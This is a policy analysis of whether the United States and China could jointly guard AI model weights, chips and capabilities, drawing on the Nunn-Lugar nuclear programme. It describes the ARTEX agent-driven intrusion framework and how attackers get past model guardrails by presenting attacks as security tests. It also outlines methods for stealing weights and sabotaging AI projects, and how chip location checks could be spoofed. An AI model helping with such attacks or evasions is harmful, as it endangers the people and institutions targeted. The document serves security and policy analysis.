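The program that worried the NCSC most was ARTEX, which directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes intrusions that took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In South Korea, criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies kept circulating, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

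ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user has to connect it to one. It can work with American frontier models, but Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attackers' systems that investigators examined. According to the FBI, this is because the models are capable enough, cost little, and showed no obvious guardrails when users presented an attack as a security test.

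Better protection for frontier weights would therefore have stopped few of these attacks, if any. The attackers did not need to steal a model because they could use a cheap one that was already available. For this kind of crime, s is close to 100 per cent, and the useful defences do not involve securing weights. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI advises likely victims to contain intrusions automatically and have a person approve payments. If Washington and Beijing wanted to work together against such attacks, they would do better to discuss how AI companies screen customers than how they secure weights.

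More powerful hacking models are also becoming easier to get. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Anthropic's own Claude Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in saying so. But if the finding is right, criminals have little reason to break into a data centre for a model of that class, because they can download one.

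The newest models are different, because someone who stole one soon after its training might gain abilities that no open model could match. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the institute had planted no flaw for them to find. For each new frontier model, s probably starts low and rises as open models catch up, so most of the benefit of guarding that model comes in its first months. A programme as slow to start as the Russian one would miss that period for any model that existed when the talks began. It could still be worthwhile, because a well-guarded data centre protects each new model in turn.

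Hacking is also only one possible harm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. They argue that if the weights of such a model became public, nobody could withdraw them, and that this would be worse than theft by a rival superpower because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. The attacks of 2026 provide little evidence about this danger. For a biological model, H could be far larger than in the invented example, and s might be lower.

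### Whether both states face the same attackers

Nunn-Lugar had the advantage that the feared thief was a third party, whereas AI-assisted attacks sometimes come from the rival itself. American officials think that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI. According to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), the officials told the *New York Times* that the hackers had used ARTEX. It is unclear how serious the breaches were. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Microsoft has also found state-aligned Chinese groups using ARTEX, and that the security firms CrowdStrike and Kaspersky have described attacks by Chinese-linked hackers with ARTEX and a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI.

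Chinese officials see a threat too, but they associate it with the United States. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to the country's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. The first of the six AI risks he listed was to political and ideological security, and he accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread rumours.

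Criminals with AI tools threaten people in many countries, and there is no reason to think Chinese banks and hospitals are immune. But even if both governments recognise the danger, they may not fight it together. As long as each suspects the other of being behind some of the attacks, they will struggle to treat the remaining attackers as a common enemy.

### Safety techniques that also raise capability

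On the other side of the inequality is A, the advantage given away. Technical knowledge is the most obvious part of it. RAND describes three ways in which techniques for making AI safer can also make it more capable or more useful to a rival:

- Some work for any purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers like those they preferred. Developers can use this to make a model respect freedom and equality, or to make it follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.
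- Some can be turned around. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as practice material for training it to carry them out.
- Some lead to unexpected improvements. Researchers study the inner workings of models to check that they are safe, and in a few cases this has inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips.

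One reply is that China has skilled researchers who will discover most of these techniques anyway, so withholding them only delays that. RAND accepts that this is partly true but says that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The reply has probably become stronger since RAND made its argument in January 2025, because a Chinese company that has already built a strong hacking model would learn less from an American hacking test than it would have then.

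A better reply is that most of RAND's examples concern training and studying models, whereas much of security is about guarding them. Requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights, for example, does not improve the model. The objection is therefore serious for help with hazardous capabilities, where the safeguards are part of the model's training, but much weaker for help with securing weights and chips.

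### Safer systems and riskier use

American officials worried that making Pakistan's nuclear weapons safer could encourage it to take more risks with them, and RAND applies the same concern to AI. If Chinese AI systems became more reliable and easier to control, China might use them in more dangerous settings, including its armed forces. This could make China a stronger competitor. It could also lead to a crisis if systems that were safer than before, but still unreliable, made a mistake in those settings.

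Total risk is the number of uses multiplied by the chance of an accident in each. To use invented numbers again, if safety help halved that chance but China then used the systems three times as often, the total risk would rise by half. Whether this would happen depends on what limits China's use now. If its armed forces are waiting for more reliable AI, help would lead them to deploy it sooner. If competition with the United States would make them deploy it regardless, help would only make the result less dangerous. RAND does not estimate which is more likely, and there seems to be no good public evidence on the question.

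Theft protection raises this problem in a milder form. It might make a company more willing to train a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because the company believes it can keep the model contained. But it does not make a model reliable enough to fly a drone, so it gives a general no new reason to deploy the model.

### Leaving the other side's laboratories open to spies

Each state may also want the other's AI companies to stay easy to spy on. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, is enough to spy on projects at most of them. A government that helped its rival fix such flaws would also stop its own intelligence service from using them. In the inequality, thefts by criminals count as a harm to the helper, but thefts by its own spies count as a benefit. The ideal security measure for the helper would therefore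 stop every thief except its own spies, and no sensible recipient would accept it.

In Russia, the Americans' regular access to the sites partly made up for this. But visitors on an agreed tour of an AI company would see much less than a hacker reading its messages.

Secrecy can also endanger the state that achieves it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost every mental task. The paper assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies could get into the project, rivals would keep pace by stealing its results. If the spies were kept out, a rival that expected to lose the race might attack the project before it was finished.

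Katzke and Futerman think the two states can escape this by agreeing not to race and checking that both keep the agreement. In their illustrative scoring, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. But this result depends heavily on assuming that racing alone brings little reward. If the lone racer got 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

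### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this theory, a state will treat a rival close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival would control the system or lose control of it, and will try to disable the project. Because each state expects this, neither makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence.

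The theory assumes that sabotage is fairly easy. A state would start by spying. Next, it could use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data, damage the weights or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and then use missiles. The final step would be a wider conflict.

Better protection could weaken this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with missile defence in the Cold War, which risked making one side feel safe enough to strike first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its largest data centres. They add that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

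If they are right, an American government that helped China harden its AI projects would weaken its own deterrent, and A could be larger than everything else in the inequality. If they are wrong about how easy sabotage is, or about whether a government would risk war by attempting it, much of this loss disappears. Nobody has tested the theory in a real crisis.

### Defences against criminals and defences against states

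Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep both deterrence and protection. They propose security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who would leak weights on principle, but not the most capable states. They say stronger security would take years, make rivals more likely to attack, and drive away foreign researchers, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

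This gap between the two kinds of defence already exists at two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security reviews that put both at or just below the third level of RAND's five-level scale. A company at that level can keep out criminal groups without state backing but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Few security experts seem to think this balance is desirable. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, describes experts calling for stronger safeguards, more investment and closer government oversight.

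Separating protection against theft from protection against sabotage works best where the two attacks require different things. A thief has to get a very large file out of the building, so a cap on outgoing data is a strong defence against theft. That cap doesn't protect the power supply or the cooling system, and server locks don't protect against missiles. A state could therefore help its rival prevent theft and still be able to destroy the data centre.

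The case for protecting a rival's AI assets is weaker when the threat comes from insiders. An employee who could copy weights for a criminal could also corrupt a training run for a foreign government, and staff checks make both harder. These checks would leave foreign governments with fewer quiet ways to interfere and more reason to consider violent ones. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks against AI projects so that they do not have to use missiles. By that reasoning, the insider defences they also recommend could make a crisis more dangerous.

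AI is also narrowing the gap between criminals and states. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. If criminals gain skills that only governments used to have, a company will need defences to stop them that would also stop today's government hackers. States will improve too, and they have more money and patience, so some gap may remain. But a promise to protect AI assets only against criminals would need regular revision, and each revision would reduce the rival's ability to interfere.

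Preventing proliferation is easier to separate from protecting against sabotage with chips than with weights. Tracking chips and stopping smugglers does little to protect a data centre from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues even count these measures as support for deterrence, because they keep large numbers of chips away from groups that threats would not restrain. This may be why their comparison with Nunn-Lugar covers China's chips but not its weights. Even with chips, the two states' interests differ. The smuggling route that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example ends in China, so the United States would be asking China to help stop a trade that benefits Chinese companies.

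## Technical studies of whether AI assets can be guarded and counted

A state that helps a rival prevent theft will want to know whether the help is working. In Russia the two sides could find out partly by counting, because the programme supplied measuring equipment and databases that let a site check its plutonium against its records. Counting works fairly well for chips but fails completely for model weights.

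### The accounting equation

Nuclear accountants compare what a site should have with what it does have:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, applies this to one defined area over a set period. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 15 and finds 104 at the end. It should have 105, so 1 kilogram is missing:

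100 + 20 − 15 − 104 = 1

The shortfall could come from measurement error rather than theft, because staff have to weigh and sample plutonium powders and liquids, and no measurement is exact. If each of the four figures has a typical error of 0.5 per cent, the errors are 0.5, 0.1, 0.075 and 0.52 kilograms. Independent errors partly cancel, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.73 kilograms. Even without theft, a plant would then show a shortfall of 1 kilogram or more about one year in twelve. If better instruments cut the errors to 0.1 per cent, the combined error would fall to about 0.15 kilograms, and a missing kilogram would be very hard to attribute to measurement error.

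Physical counts are also slow. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers them the most reliable way to detect gradual losses, but expects sites to catch a sudden theft sooner by monitoring their processes and containers.

The arithmetic is simpler for things that staff can count one at a time, such as sealed containers. The count should match the records exactly, and any difference needs investigating.

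### Why the equation fails for model weights

A company can count copies of a model's weights in the same way, but the count won't reveal a theft. If the company starts the year with three copies, makes none, deletes none and finds three at the end, the result is 3 + 0 − 0 − 3 = 0. The result is still zero if a thief has copied one of the files. The equation works for plutonium because a thief has to take the material away, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and better record-keeping cannot change that.

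Nuclear sites count their material and also protect it with containment and surveillance, meaning seals, cameras and barriers. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* treats accountancy as a complement to these measures. A company that guards model weights has only containment and surveillance, and if these fail it may never learn of a theft.

A theft of model weights is probably easiest to notice while the file is leaving, because the file is so large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of a frontier model in the terabytes. But a popular model also sends out a lot of legitimate data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and that 1,000 servers each send customers 1,000 words a second, at about 6 bytes a word. Together they send out 2 terabytes every four days, so under a limit on the whole data centre, a theft could look the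 same as a few days of ordinary business. A limit on each server works much better, because a thief who controlled one server would need more than ten years to get the file out at that rate. A thief who controlled all of them would still need only four days.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect customers, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

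### Why it works better for chips

Chips are items, like sealed containers. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 400, sends 100 away and counts 10,250 at the end:

10,000 + 400 − 100 − 10,250 = 50

Counting chips requires no weighing, so measurement error cannot explain why 50 are missing. Either the records are wrong or someone has taken the chips, and serial numbers would identify the missing ones.

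However, the equation does not track who is using the chips. Unlike plutonium, chips can be rented from a distance. A customer in another country can train a model on them over the internet, and the year-end count will still be correct because no chips have moved. The US Commerce Department has written new rules on such remote access. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in November 2026 that it was applying the rules worldwide and wanted Congress to give them a basis in statute.

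A simple count also hides differences between chips. *Our latest work*, a list of research summaries from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimates that Broadcom's shipments of one type of AI chip rose by about 65 per cent in a single quarter of 2026, while the computing power they provided doubled. It also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. An inventory would therefore have to record what each chip can do, and inspectors would need to update their measures as the hardware changed.

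### RAND's five security levels

A company cannot confirm that its weights are safe by counting them, so it has to judge the strength of its defences. RAND's study has become the usual scale for this. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Security teams in any industry would recognise most of them, such as exploiting software flaws, misusing stolen passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing staff and breaking into buildings, but a few are specific to AI. RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of the 38.

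The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Many of them helped estimate how feasible each attack method would be for five classes of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for the two most capable classes, which consist mainly of state hackers. RAND then defined five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop.

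| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard security products, login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Few ways to reach the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
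| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The extra layers matter because their effects multiply. If an attacker had a one in three chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in nine, and eight layers about one in 6,600. But this holds only if the layers fail independently. An administrator with access to several of them could get past them all at once, which may be why the experts agreed that insiders were a major risk.

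The experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought level 3 was enough to stop anyone, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

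The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND suspects they understate the threat. Several national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Still, two governments could use the scale to discuss security without exposing any particular company. They could agree, for example, that models with certain abilities need level 4, and leave each company to work out how to reach it.

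### What level developers have reached

The best public estimates put the leading American companies at about level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post from mid-2026, describes their defences as "broadly equivalent" to that level. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. The two estimates are fairly close, but neither source gives a full audit that an outsider could check.

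Anthropic has also adopted some measures from level 4. It restricts which programs can run on certain machines and limits outgoing data, though it enforces this limit in its network, while RAND recommends doing so in hardware. But its record in 2026 shows how uneven a company's security can be. In March a badly configured publishing system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it, and Anthropic accidentally published source code for one of its products. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. None of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites them as evidence of a low baseline of security.

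Companies' published plans give little more detail. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security at levels 2 to 4, depending on a model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the framework does not specify the security measures, because the company expects them to change substantially. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, adds that these levels are only recommendations and that nobody outside the company can enforce them.

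There seems to be no comparable public estimate for any Chinese developer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such policies by 2025, including one from South Korea and one from the United Arab Emirates but none from China. This may reflect publishing habits more than security. Still, without public information, an American official who wanted to help protect Chinese weights would not know where to start, much as the Energy Department did not know what Russian sites needed until it had surveyed them.

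RAND also warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against domestic organisations. Even a company that can keep out foreign hackers can hardly refuse its own government.

The levels keep changing because they depend on what attackers can do. The same blog post reports that the time between someone discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that installs security updates once a month might have been safe from most criminals in 2022 but would not be now. The fences at Mayak also needed maintenance, but thieves' ability to get past them did not improve nearly as quickly.

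In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which covers data centres at level 5, the highest security level. They want it to be easy to update and to interfere as little as possible with researchers' work, which addresses one of the main objections from RAND's experts. A written standard helps in designing a building, but it is not evidence that anyone can yet keep out the most capable states.

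### Checking where chips are

Progress on chips has been more practical, partly because governments already control their export. The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have the Secretary of Commerce set standards for security mechanisms in chips. According to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill, the legislation would require location checks on advanced AI chips and make chipmakers report signs that buyers had diverted them.

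Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways a company could comply: inspect the facility, obtain a written statement from the owner, or have the chip answer a signal. Inspection is closest to what the Americans did in Russia. A written statement is the cheapest option and the easiest to fake.

The signal method limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a message from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within 4 milliseconds must be no more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther from the server by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Checks from several servers narrow the area where the chip could be. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms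 Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Timing a chip's reply to a server is better for identifying the chip's region than its building. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 4-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not prove that the chip was still in Vietnam. Inspectors would have to check doubtful cases in person.

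The chip industry has said different things in public and in private about whether all this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about his account. On 30 November Nvidia said that its own tool for verifying chips' identity and location already covered more than 100,000 chips, and that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use it. Nvidia also checks some customers' sites after delivery.

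Nvidia's tracking of 100,000 chips is a start, but Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, about as many as Nvidia tracks.

Congress had still not passed the bill in early December. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office posted in July, reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes one advocate who gave at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion up to a 65 per cent chance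 of passing. The Senate has passed a separate bill to reward people who report smuggling, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), but the House had not yet voted on it as of May.

Some security experts object to adding new functions to chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could exploit the location checks. This objection applies more to signals built into the chip than to inspections, which don't change the hardware. Chinese buyers also have reason to suspect that a chip that reports its location to an American company might do other things, the same worry Pakistan had about American code locks.

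A more basic limitation is that all these measures are American controls on American exports, meant mainly to keep chips out of China. They are closer to customs enforcement than to Nunn-Lugar. A shared inventory would require both countries to declare their chips, including those that China makes itself. Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some sites. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Such estimates could help inspectors judge whether a declaration was plausible, although small sites would be much easier to miss.

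Either government might also hesitate to hand over a list of its data centres, because under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the theory of deterrence by sabotage, the other could use it as a list of targets. Primakov had a similar fear when the Americans wanted to count Russia's warheads.

### How capabilities spread without theft

Even if AI assets were perfectly guarded and counted, a dangerous capability could still spread if a developer published the model's weights, a competitor trained its own model on the original's answers, or other researchers worked out how to build something equivalent.

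RAND left open-weight models out of its study because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download another. This matters especially for China, which has what Stewart calls a "heavily open-weight ecosystem". An American offer to help a Chinese company guard its weights makes sense only for models the company keeps private or has not yet released.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. Hacking ability may have spread faster. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos only about five months after selected users first got Mythos Preview, although Anthropic presumably had Mythos for some time before that.

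Distillation means training another model on a model's answers, so it doesn't require downloading the model itself. RAND includes it among the 38 methods, and its level 3 includes a limit on how many requests each account can make. But guards and encryption do little against distillation, because the competitor gets the answers through the service the company sells. A competitor can also get around the request limit by spreading its questions over many accounts. The developer then has to identify competitors among its customers, which depends more on screening customers and spotting patterns in their requests than on protecting a file.

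The American and Chinese governments disagree about whether distillation is wrong. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of using it to copy American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks between the two governments in July. Their defence has some merit, since developers everywhere use distillation and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is stronger when a company has broken terms of service it agreed to, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

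It is also unclear how much distillation has helped. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and each side has an interest in its own version. For a security agreement, the dispute may matter more than the answer, because Washington and Beijing seem to lack the shared understanding of theft that Washington and Moscow had for plutonium in the 1990s.

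The remaining route is independent rediscovery of the ideas behind a model's design and training. RAND notes that these ideas take up far less space than the weights. An engineer can remember a model's design, and many engineers need to know it. In a later report on protecting such ideas, RAND identified 44 ways to steal them. It concluded that they are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation, although companies could still reduce the risk substantially. But security cannot prevent a competent rival from having the same idea, and a rival that knows something has worked elsewhere will find it easier to keep looking.

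Knowledge of how nuclear weapons work also spread, but guarding plutonium remained worthwhile because someone who understood a bomb still needed the material, which is very hard to make. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the large number of chips needed for training. This comparison no longer holds once someone publishes a model, because running it may take only a gaming graphics card.

### How long a secured model stays worth securing

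Plutonium-239, the kind used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A kilogram that Russia locked up in 1994 has barely decayed since, so a fence that took thirteen years to build still protected material about as dangerous as when the work began.

An AI model keeps its lead for a much shorter time. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls 13-fold a year. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases this estimate on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. At that rate, the cost halves in a little over three months and would have fallen about 90-fold in the 21 months that Russia and the United States took to get from their agreement on nuclear material to the first surveys.

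The rate of decline varies a lot between cases. In Roodman and Bye's main example, a model scored 75 per cent on a science test for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later another did so for about 0.04 cents. The cost fell 750-fold, whereas the average rate would give a fall of less than 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost halves in about seven months.

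These figures measure the cost of using a model, not of building one, so a fall in price doesn't mean that a criminal group can train its own frontier model. None of the five tests measures help with weapons, and developers might keep dangerous biology out of the cheap models they sell or publish. The estimate is therefore best used as a sign of how quickly an exclusive ability becomes common. The time open models take to catch up is a more direct measure of how long secrecy lasts.

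The invented example, in which better security saved $4 billion a year as long as thieves had no substitute, can be used to put a rough value on that time. If substitutes appear steadily, from none on the day a model is finished to full equivalents after 12 months, the total saving is $2 billion, and three-quarters of it comes in the first six months. Help that began nine months late would save only $125 million, the same amount that the remaining three months of help would cost at the example's price of $500 million a year.

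This covers only one model, not its successors in the same data centre. The result also depends on why the model's value falls. A model that can help make a biological weapon can still do so when it is old. Guarding it stops being useful only when similar help is available elsewhere. If developers managed to keep such abilities out of open models, a single set of weights could remain worth protecting for years.

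### Verdicts on weights, chips and capabilities

Model weights are worth guarding but cannot be inventoried. A well-run company can probably keep them from most criminals, and should be able to protect them better than the leading American companies do now. There is no good public evidence that anyone can keep them from the most capable states. Rivals could compare standards or test each other's methods on harmless models, but neither could ever confirm that the other still had the only copies. Any help with guarding a model's weights has to be in place before the model is finished, or very soon afterwards.

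Of the AI assets, compute most resembles what Nunn-Lugar protected. Inspectors could count chips, check serial numbers and narrow down locations with existing or nearly ready equipment, and a missing chip would leave a gap in the records. They would also need rules on remote use, because they could count every chip and still not know who was using it or what it was running. The main obstacles are that existing tools cover only some American chips and that both countries would have to reveal where their most valuable machines are.

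A dangerous capability cannot be guarded or counted once the weights of a comparable model are public. Before that, safeguards and customer screening help, but the decision whether to publish the weights probably matters most, because nobody can reverse a release. An agreement between the United States and China to guard their weights would achieve little if companies in either country could publish the weights of models with the same abilities.

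## Private owners, their money and their legal limits

A company usually decides for itself whether to publish a model's weights or give foreign engineers access to them. The Americans who worked at Mayak didn't have to deal with a private owner, because the Russian state owned the plutonium and the buildings there. A minister could sign an approval for American surveyors to enter the site.

### Who could sign, open the doors or give orders

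| | Russian nuclear site, 1990s | American AI developer | Chinese AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sign an agreement | The minister of atomic energy | The government for itself, and each company for itself | The government, and companies probably only with its approval |
| Who could admit a foreign team | The government in Moscow | The company and its cloud provider, within export law | The company, with official permission |
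| Who could give orders | The ministry | Washington can forbid exports, but no general federal law makes companies guard weights | The state and the Communist Party |

In the United States, the owner of a model's weights may not own the data centre where they are stored. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the ways to use its Mythos Preview model. Copies of the weights are therefore presumably in other companies' data centres, and a visiting security team would need consent from both the developer and its host.

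A president can still persuade companies to sign commitments. At the end of September 2026, Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). But the accord is voluntary, and companies can stay out of voluntary schemes. In June 2026, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for government review, as OpenAI and Google were already doing (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

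China has noticed the weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes an August post by a social media account that often signals official thinking in Beijing. The post said there could be no substantive talks until Washington proved that its AI companies were under the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

The small number of companies helps, but it does not make up for private ownership as fully as some people think. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen frontier organisations across both countries and describes all of them as closely tied to the state. But the ties are much looser in the United States, where Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon full access to its Claude models, partly over their possible use for mass surveillance. The Pentagon banned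 Claude, and Anthropic took the dispute to court. The director of a Russian weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to defy the ministry in this way.

Private ownership doesn't rule out foreign inspection. Both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit private chemical plants. A 1998 American law lets officials seek a search warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement, but Congress would have to pass a similar law. Companies would probably object more to inspectors who worked for a rival government than to staff of an international body.

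### A budget that Anthropic earns in nine days

The Nunn-Lugar effort cost about $1.65 billion across all departments in fiscal 2013. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's November 2026 article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At that rate, ignoring inflation, the company takes in the programme's 2013 budget about every nine days. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is more than 500 times that budget.

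However, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, and its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to put chips and customers ahead of a more secure building. A foreign grant on the scale of Nunn-Lugar would be too small to change those priorities.

Much less is public about the finances of Chinese developers. Alibaba and Baidu can pay for AI out of their large established businesses, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has published little about its accounts. China Focus says that several of the frontier organisations depend on the state for money, but gives no figures. If a Chinese developer ran short, Beijing could pay for its security and would be very unlikely to let Americans pay instead.

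### Companies that spend too little on security

Even a rich company may spend too little on security, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. This is a good reason for someone else to step in, but usually not for a foreign government to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a more secure data centre costs an extra $0.5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points. A company that would lose $10 billion from a theft gains only $0.2 billion a year from the upgrade, so it won't pay for the extra security. If the theft would cost the rest of the country another $40 billion, the country's total gain is 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. The government then has good reason to require the upgrade or subsidise it.

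A foreign government has a role only if most of the harm would fall abroad. Suppose the theft would cost the rest of the company's country $5 billion and a rival country $100 billion. The upgrade would then be worth $0.3 billion at home, still less than it costs, and $2 billion to the rival. Criminals with a stolen Chinese model might well attack mainly American banks, and the United States would then have reason to offer something other than cash in return for better Chinese security.

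### Help other than cash

Chinese developers would probably want chips most. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any deal that gives China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models. Chips would be an even stranger reward for better security, because the recipient could use them to train more dangerous models, which would also need guarding.

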